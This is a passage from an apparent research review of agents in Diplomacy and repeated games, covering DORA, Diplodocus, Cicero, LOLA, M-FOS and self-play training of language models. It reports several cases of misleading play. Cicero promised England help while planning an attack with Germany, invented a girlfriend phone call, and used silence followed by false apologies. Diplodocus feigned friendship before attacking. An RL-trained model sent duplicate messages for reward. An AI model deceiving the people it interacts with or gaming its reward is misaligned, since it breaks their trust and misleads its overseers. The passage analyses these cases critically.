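Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested this with an agent, DORA, which learned from self-play without any human games. On each turn, one network proposes candidate actions for every player and another estimates the value of the positions that would follow. An algorithm then looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium among the candidates, and DORA plays its part of that equilibrium. This is explicit planning one turn ahead, with the other players modeled as behaving like DORA.

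In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after a statistical correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, so it was still far from equilibrium.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. One comparison agent was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Another, SearchBot, adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

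| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8 |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4 |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2 |

DORA scored more than an even share against DipNet, a fairly weak player, but less than an even share against SearchBot. SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs, though, so DORA wasn't simply the weaker of the two. The two runs in the last two rows used the same training method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the game has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

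### Staying close to human play

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), keeps self-play and search but penalises play that looks unlike a person's. Each player $i$ in the plan maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

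Here $u_i$ is the expected reward and $\tau_i$ is a policy that a network learned by imitating human games. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as $\pi_i$ puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose a player expects a reward of 0.3 from attacking a neighbour and 0.2 from holding, and people in this position attack 10% of the time. The odds of attacking are then $\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.1/\lambda}$.

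| $\lambda$ | Probability of attacking (%) |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.01 | more than 99.9 |

The player imitates people when $\lambda$ is large and takes the action with the higher reward when $\lambda$ is small, even if people seldom choose that action. In Diplomacy, each player's reward depends on everyone's choices, so the algorithm revises all the players' policies over many iterations.

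The agent, Diplodocus, uses different values of $\lambda$ for predicting and for playing. When it predicts what everyone will do, it draws each player's $\lambda$ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own action with $\lambda = 0.0001$ (except on the first turn, when a higher value makes its openings more varied and human-like). In the example, it would expect a neighbour with $\lambda = 0.1$ to attack 23% of the time, but it would attack almost every time in the neighbour's place.

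The researchers also built a simpler agent, BRBot, which learns a best response to the imitation policy. But the imitation policy blunders more often than people do, so an agent trained against it can come to rely on mistakes that people won't make.

BRBot, DORA and two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of $\lambda$ played in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, humans and agents, that played at least five games.

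| Participant | Rank by Elo rating | Average score (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25 ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13 ± 3 | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA's networks became worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy as its score rose.

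*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of a game against Diplodocus by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a later Diplomacy agent. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. This support had no tactical use but looked like an offer of friendship. Once he had begun to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

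Diplodocus's search looks only one turn ahead and starts afresh each turn, so if it planned this apparent trap several turns in advance, the plan had to come from what its networks had learned. Alternatively, the friendly orders may have scored well when Diplodocus gave them, and the attack may have scored better once Zijlstra was exposed. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

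### Cicero: from conversation to plan

The full game adds conversation. Self-play alone would not teach an agent to converse with people, since two copies of an agent have no reason to develop a human language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that combines a similar planning method with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games.

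Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. A network trained on human games first estimates each player's likely orders from the board and the conversation. The planning algorithm then shifts those estimates towards orders that would benefit that player, so a promise counts for less if the player would gain by breaking it. When Cicero predicts a player's orders, it uses only the messages it has exchanged with that player. It therefore doesn't expect a victim to defend against an attack that Cicero has arranged privately with someone else.

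Cicero then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is its prediction for the other players and $\tau_i$ is the imitation policy given the conversation. With $\lambda = 0.003$, the second term is small, so Cicero mostly maximises reward but leans towards what a person who had said the same things would do.

Cicero gives its language model the action it plans to take and an action for the recipient. It picks the recipient's action from those the recipient seems likely to take, choosing the one that is best for Cicero. The model then writes messages that fit both actions, such as a request for support.

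In one published example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and pulls back its fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. If England demands that France also vacate two important locations, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

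Cicero reacts to the messages it receives, and it also tests its own messages before sending them. For each candidate message, it recalculates what all the players would do if it were sent, and it discards messages that lower the expected value of its planned action. This is response anticipation in the full sense, but it applies only to messages because all players write their orders at the same time.

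The filter's benefit seems modest. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 test situations and preferred the accepted ones 62% of the time. The filter is also limited to the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect a relationship later in the game.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games. The other players weren't told that they were facing an AI agent.

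### How much did the talking matter, and was it honest?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could communicate in some form and four of which could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Conversation may help copies of Cicero less than it helps people, so this doesn't show that Cicero's messages were useless in the league. In about two dozen further games with humans, Cicero won nearly every time, but people could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players.

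Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception* (2023), citing game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England. In another game, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

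Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, gives a more mixed account in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. He says Cicero generally didn't lie about its moves. When it was about to attack someone, every honest message would have hurt its plan, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and people often accepted the excuse. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this apology from human players, who often say the same after failing to reply.

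The two sides are partly judging different things. The developers tried to make each message match the orders Cicero planned at that moment, while Park and colleagues ask whether its behaviour systematically led people to believe something false. Silence can mislead a player, and so can a promise that matched Cicero's plan when it was made, because Cicero replans after every message and isn't bound by its earlier promises.

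Some messages also contradicted Cicero's plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them. The promise to England may have slipped through, or it may have been compatible with the planned orders when Cicero sent it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the message with Cicero's plan at the time. The girlfriend excuse had nothing to do with any orders, so it most likely came from imitating human chat. These messages deceived people, but they are weak evidence that Cicero planned to create a false belief.

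### Language models as players

More recent work has mostly used general language models in place of Cicero's specialised parts. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model towards an equilibrium policy in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Fine-tuning alone helped little because a turn has too many possible combinations of orders. Performance against six DipNets improved significantly once the model chose its orders through a series of smaller decisions.

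A model that can talk may still fail to use conversation strategically. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1, a strong reasoning model at the time, won far fewer supply centres with negotiation switched on than without it. Most of the models tested also failed to change strategy after a betrayal. These models are now well over a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of negotiation, the software prompts the model to write down which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to keep those agreements. Researchers can compare these notes with the orders the model then gives, though a match wouldn't prove that the notes guided the orders.

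Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of this software to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each centre it lost, with smaller rewards for holding more centres than at the start and for sending messages. The model improved in one training run. In another it stalled, apparently because it never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game.

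In the successful run, the model increasingly asked other players questions, proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence and wrote in the persona of Napoleon. It also sent duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each, and began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The model seems to have learned the habit from the rewarded messages and carried it over to the diary entries.

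The questions and proposals might reflect a better understanding of the other players, or they might be habits too. Yan and colleagues say that causal relationships remain largely untested, though they did add ten of the learned behaviours to an untrained model's instructions, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games per condition, but the significance it reports is consistent with twenty. With ten, the gain would be borderline significant. Even a clearly significant gain would show only that the behaviours help, which they could do without the model predicting how others will react to them.

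### What reward, human data and search contributed

The DORA study gives the clearest comparison, because Bakhtin and colleagues retrained the older agents with the same type of network as DORA. Each score is for one agent playing against six copies of the original SearchBot.

| Human games | Search | Reward training | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 2.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13.9 |
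| No | Yes | Yes | 11.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 36.3 |

The third row is DORA. The opponents are programs built from human games, so the exact figures may not carry over to people, but DORA also did poorly in the human tournament.

The successful agents learned from human data which conventions to expect. DORA used both search and reinforcement learning, but because it trained without human games, it predicted players unlike those it faced. Cicero also learned from human data how messages relate to moves, so when a player refused a truce, it predicted a higher chance of an attack.

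Search used those expectations to choose an action, comparing each candidate against the other players' predicted moves. Adding search to imitation raised the score from 2.1% to 13.9%. In Cicero, search also predicted how players would act after each possible message, which is the only step here that clearly counts as anticipating responses. Engineers designed that step, so the agent didn't discover it through reward.

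The agent learned most of its judgement about what happens after the current turn from reward training. Its search stops after one turn and relies on a value network to estimate how the game will go from there, including how others will react. Training that network by self-play accounts for much of the rise in score from 13.9% to 36.3%, although the agent also got better at proposing candidate moves. These scores can't show whether the value network represents other players' later reactions or has only learned which positions tend to turn out well.

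## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: anticipating how others learn

Cicero's search predicted what other players would do on the current turn. If another player is learning, an agent can also try to influence that player's policy in later games, which is called opponent shaping. Much of the research on it uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where five numbers can describe a simple policy and researchers can calculate its value exactly.

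In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table below gives the row player's rewards in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. In a single round, two self-interested players therefore both defect and get −2 each, although they could have had −1 each by cooperating. If the game repeats, a player can make its cooperation depend on the other's. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

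With a discount factor of 0.96, the total reward from playing against tit-for-tat is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always cooperate:}\quad & -1\,(1 + 0.96 + 0.96^2 + \dots) = -25\\
\text{always defect:}\quad & 0 - 2\,(0.96 + 0.96^2 + \dots) = -48
\end{aligned}
$$

Even an opponent that plans ahead can't gain by defecting here. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, by contrast, such an opponent could gain by undercutting most of the pricing algorithms. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are too, because a player who starts cooperating with an unconditional defector lowers its own payoff from −2 to −3. Independent learners usually end up in the equilibrium where both always defect.

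### Why independent learners defect

In this game, cooperating always costs a player one point, and the other player's cooperation is always worth two. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $p$ after the player cooperates and $q$ after the player defects. Cooperating once costs one point now and adds $2(p-q)$ points, on average, in the next round. It pays if

$$0.96 \times 2(p-q) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p - q > 0.52$$

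If $p$ and $q$ start at random values between 0 and 1, only about 11% of opponents reciprocate strongly enough to give a learner reason to cooperate. Most learners therefore first learn to defect more. As they do, their own $p$ and $q$ both fall towards zero and the gap between the two shrinks, which gives the other player even less reason to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it improves its policy as though the other player's policy were fixed. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two players' parameters and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. Player 1's naive update is

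$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant mutual defection.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) replaces the opponent's current parameters with the ones it will have after one naive update. Player 1 tries to increase

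$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the opponent's step size. If the update is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Player 1 now needs the gradient of this with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the last product depend on $\theta^1$, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the part in which $\theta^1$ changes the opponent's update. The result is

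$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The extra term multiplies two quantities. One is how much player 1 would gain from each change in the opponent's parameters. The other is how player 1's own parameters affect the direction in which the opponent learns.

A simplified case shows how this can favour reciprocity. Suppose the opponent cooperates in half of all rounds, whatever happens, and can learn to change only that share. The agent currently cooperates with probability $p = 0.6$ after the opponent cooperates and $q = 0.4$ after it defects. Without discounting, the gradients of the agent's average reward are as follows.

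| Learning rule | Gradient for $p$ | Gradient for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LOLA, $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.14 | −0.86 |
| LOLA, $\eta = 0.5$ | +1.3 | −2.3 |

The naive learner lowers both probabilities, $p$ and $q$, because it treats the opponent's policy as fixed and cooperating earns one point less than defecting. With $\eta = 0.5$, the agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than a half, the opponent's gradient favours cooperation. With $\eta = 0.1$, the agent's predicted influence on the opponent is too small, and it still learns to defect.

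Predicting the opponent's update isn't enough by itself. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) emphasises, LOLA treats that update as a function of the agent's own parameters. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) compared LOLA with competitive gradient descent, which takes the opponent's next step into account but, according to their analysis, doesn't shape it. Competitive gradient descent converged to mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

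### LOLA against naive learners

Foerster and colleagues gave the agents exact gradients and measured the average reward per round.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA does better than its opponent, but the opponent also does better than it would against another naive learner. An agent does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether its opponent is a naive learner or uses LOLA. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, does no better than first-order LOLA.

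In the main experiment, the researchers counted 81% of LOLA agents' play as tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, since their average reward would then have been about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figure fell to 66.4%, with an average reward of −1.17. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers, who hadn't built tit-for-tat into the learning rule, were surprised when it emerged.

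They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Each agent has a colour and gets one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### What LOLA has to know

That 80% depended on direct access to the opponent's parameters. Without it, an agent can fit an opponent model to the actions it has seen:

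$$\hat{\theta}^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta^2}(a^2_t \mid s_t)$$

and use $\hat{\theta}^2$ in the LOLA update. In the Coin Game, this lowered the share of own-colour coins to about 60%. Many different sets of weights can make a neural network behave in the same way, so a model that predicts the opponent's actions well may still mispredict how its weights will change.

LOLA also needs the opponent's rewards to calculate the gradient of $V^2$, and it assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with a known step size. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Willi and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other's learning but doesn't account for being shaped in return.

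One possible fix is to have each agent assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other makes the same assumption, and so on. In a simple test game, adding these levels of assumption made the two agents' assumptions more consistent when the assumed step size was small. With a step size of 0.1, a measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 for the sixth-order version. With a step size of 1, the same measure rose from 128 to 131,072.

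Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to produce a pair of updates, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that satisfy both of these equations:

$$f_1 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2)$$

Each agent's update is then the right step given the other's update. The method, called COLA, converged for a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it reached nearly the best possible joint reward but didn't learn tit-for-tat. The researchers also proved that consistent updates can still move agents away from stable solutions of a game, a fault that earlier researchers had attributed to LOLA's inconsistency.

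### Training over many updates

LOLA calculates the opponent's next update. An agent could instead learn by trial and error which behaviour makes opponents more useful to it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) treats these as the two main approaches in the field.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method of the second kind, M-FOS. It turns the opponent's entire learning process into a longer game. Each step of this longer game is one complete repeated prisoner's dilemma, after which the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. M-FOS maximises its total reward over 100 such steps:

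$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise this sum without a model of how the opponent learns. If a sacrifice at step 5 leads the opponent to cooperate at step 50, the sacrifice raises the sum, so training reinforces it.

M-FOS still needs information about its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it observes both players' current policies. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues used a version that works from past play.

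Against naive learners, M-FOS discovered extortion, a family of strategies that Press and Dyson had described mathematically only in 2012. For example, suppose an agent cooperates after 75% of its opponent's cooperative moves and never after a defection. An opponent that always defects gets −2 per round. One that always cooperates averages

$$0.75(-1) + 0.25(-3) = -1.5$$

so a learner following its own reward learns to cooperate. The extorting agent then averages −0.75, which is better than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Of the gain over mutual defection, it takes 1.25 points and leaves the opponent 0.5.

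M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once a learner cooperated consistently, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the learner's responses oscillated. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents to play each other, starting mostly with naive learners as opponents and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. Two agents trained this way settled into something like tit-for-tat.

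### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this training schedule worked. An agent learning to play against an extorting agent earns more reward by cooperating than by defecting. In the example, the gap between $p$ and $q$ is 0.75, well above the 0.52 needed for this. So when two extorting agents train together, each has a reason to cooperate more, and extortion can turn into mutual cooperation.

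This process needs naive learners to start. Agents trained over many of their opponents' updates learned to cooperate with each other when the group also included naive learners, but stayed in mutual defection when it didn't. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this defection to the agents no longer seeing anyone learn during their games, which leaves them with no experience of how defecting changes an opponent's later behaviour.

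The same account explains why LOLA agents that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, while those that looked many updates ahead got low rewards. Each agent simulates the other's updates, starting from the other's actual parameters. After a few updates, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, but after many it has become a naive learner that has given in to extortion. Both agents therefore learn to extort, and neither gives in. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy forced the learner into unfair cooperation.

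A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of parallel games, so a single move in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update then affects every game in the next batch. The researchers' own training method, COALA-PG, accounts for this by crediting each move with the later rewards from the whole batch. Agents trained this way extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. M-FOS's update rule puts too much weight on the current game's reward, and when the researchers applied it to the same kind of network, the whole group ended up defecting.

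### Cooperation without watching anyone train

Shaping in this method and in M-FOS depends on watching opponents update their policies between games. Weis and colleagues removed that requirement by using agents that adapt to each other within a single game.

Each game lasts 100 rounds. The rewards are the same as those of Foerster and colleagues with two points added to each, so mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Each agent has a recurrent network that receives the history of the game. It plays half its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy is a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has.

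In the simplest version, each agent learns independently with a standard actor-critic policy gradient method. Across 10 random seeds, these agents learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then tried two separate changes to the training, and the agents ended up defecting under both. In one, the agents met only other learners. In the other, they still met both learners and fixed strategies, but at the start of a game they received the fixed strategy's probabilities, or a blank entry if the opponent was a learner.

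In theory, even the original agents should have defected. A player who knows that round 100 is the last has no reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks would treat a game of that length much like an endless one.

### The proposed steps

To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out, within a game, how its opponent was playing and to move towards a best response.

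They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever seemed to bring it more reward, the new agent could extort it. The actor-critic extorter got about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. Its play was irregular, and the researchers suggest it had found a complicated way to exploit this particular opponent.

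Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Within each game, the agents pushed each other towards cooperation, and the weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. With actor-critic training, however, the agents moved towards cooperation at first but later fell back into defection in some of the five runs.

In the mixed training, these steps happen together. Playing against the fixed strategies keeps rewarding agents for adapting, and adapting leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate.

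The staged experiments show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but the two failed versions may have a simpler explanation. Some random strategies reciprocate, so an agent that meets many of them learns to test its opponent and cooperate if that earns more reward. If it can't tell a learner from a fixed strategy, it will treat the learner the same way. If it receives a label that distinguishes them, it can learn a separate policy for learners, which starts out under the usual pressure to defect. Both explanations predict that the label will prevent cooperation.

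*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports that giving agents their opponent's identity also hindered cooperation in a setting where they could choose their partners. The paper attributes this to the extra burden of learning to use the information, an explanation that doesn't involve extortion.

### Influence learned in training or computed in play

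The actor-critic agent can influence its opponent without predicting the effect. Its return covers all the remaining rounds, so it includes the effects of the opponent's later reactions. If early defection followed by cooperation tends to draw concessions, training makes that sequence more likely. As with the Q-learner in the corridor, the looking ahead may have happened entirely during training.

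LOLA predicts how the other agent will learn only when it updates its own policy. During a game of the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent just looks up one of five probabilities of cooperating. The frozen LOLA policy that extorted a new learner therefore clearly shows that influence can remain after the prediction has stopped.

Some agents can shape how an opponent learns only while they keep changing their own policy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that adjusts an agent's policy after every match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. By the end of 50 matches, a naive opponent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the beginning, the opponent cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

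The agent's influence therefore came from changing its policy over time. But the final policy mostly defects, so its failure to encourage cooperation is unsurprising. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent predicted how its opponent would learn. The agent may instead have learned to reward cooperation first and exploit it later. It does respond to its opponent in some way, since two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

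Weis and colleagues also trained a variant that does compute responses before it acts. Its network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the opponent's moves. For each action available now, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward $\hat{Q}$. It then chooses action $a$ after history $x$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)}$$

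where $p(a \mid x)$ is the network's prediction of its own next action. This is response anticipation, because the simulated opponent can react differently to cooperation and defection.

This variant also learned to cooperate in the mixed training and failed in the same two altered versions. Simulating continuations was therefore not necessary for cooperation. The variant was more stable when two extorting agents trained together, but the simulations may not be the reason, because it had also learned beforehand from 200,000 games between random strategies and retrained on all its earlier games in each of 30 phases. Removing the fixed strategies also meant changing those initial games, so that comparison altered two things for this variant.

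The simulations also have only a small effect on any one move. The formula has the same form as the one that keeps Diplodocus close to human play, and the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01. Suppose the simulations put cooperation ten points ahead and the network would otherwise cooperate half the time. The agent then cooperates with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + 1} \approx 0.52$$

Larger changes build up over the 30 phases, as the network learns to predict its own slightly improved play and the simulations improve on that again. By the end, most of the tendency to cooperate may come from $p(a \mid x)$, which is a learned habit like the actor-critic policy. Setting $\beta$ to zero in a trained agent would remove the simulations' influence and show how much of the cooperation depends on them.

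## Language models trained on how others reply

A language model learns to continue huge amounts of human text, including negotiations, arguments and commentary on games, before it receives any reward. It can therefore often write a plausible reply to an offer it is considering making. If reinforcement learning then makes the model better at dealing with others, the training may have improved these predictions or taught the model to act on them. But it may instead have taught the model only which kinds of messages tend to work.

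### Self-play in text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a deck of three. One model plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which side it is on. It writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and the researchers subtract from each reward the average result for that side of that game. Training then makes everything the winning side wrote more likely, including the reasoning. Without the subtraction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

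Most of the paper is about whether training on games improves reasoning on other tasks. Training only on games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model, without any reward, raised the same model's score to 39.7%, which is more than half of that gain. Models with more prior training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, improved by 2.0 points.

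The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against random moves failed. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit a fixed opponent, whereas self-play kept making the task harder.

None of this shows that the model learned to foresee replies. The researchers used another language model to look for three kinds of reasoning in the model's output: working through cases, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. All three are useful in mathematics, where there is no opponent. In one published poker example, the opponent has already bet, and the model, holding the lowest card, compares losing one chip by folding with losing two by calling. The hand ends either way, so there is no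 reply to anticipate. In another example, the model holds the lowest card and considers betting to exploit the opponent's habit of calling. This involves a prediction about the opponent, but the conclusion is wrong because the lowest card loses whenever the opponent calls.

The researchers also tested the model on unfamiliar games against a different opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash. The table gives the percentage of games won.

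| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Base model after self-play on three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Against a new opponent, the self-play model still clearly did better than the base model. But the base model had won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker than a player making random moves, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to give usable answers. The self-play model's advantage over the instruction-trained model was between 2 and 9 points. In the negotiation game, which was part of the self-play training, the instruction-trained model did better, winning 46.2% of games compared with the self-play model's 33.2%.

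The effect on mathematics is also uncertain. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that a reward for winning reinforces tricks specific to a game along with reasoning that works elsewhere. When they reran SPIRAL's code on the same base model, the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, compared with 50% before training. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop in the rerun is only two answers, but the rerun didn't reproduce the large gain.

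A model trained this way can still write about the opponent's reply before it moves, although such a prediction may not guide the move.

A language model can also learn to write down an opponent's likely replies without being rewarded for winning. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained separate board-game programs that use tree search, then converted their searches into text. Each text explains the chosen move, often by describing an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. After training on these texts, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its games on held-out board games, up from 15%, without running a search during play. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. The model learned to write as if it were anticipating replies, but in the training texts, the search had already chosen the move when the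 program generated the explanation. The model could have learned to produce moves and explanations without basing one on the other.

### Foresight Optimization

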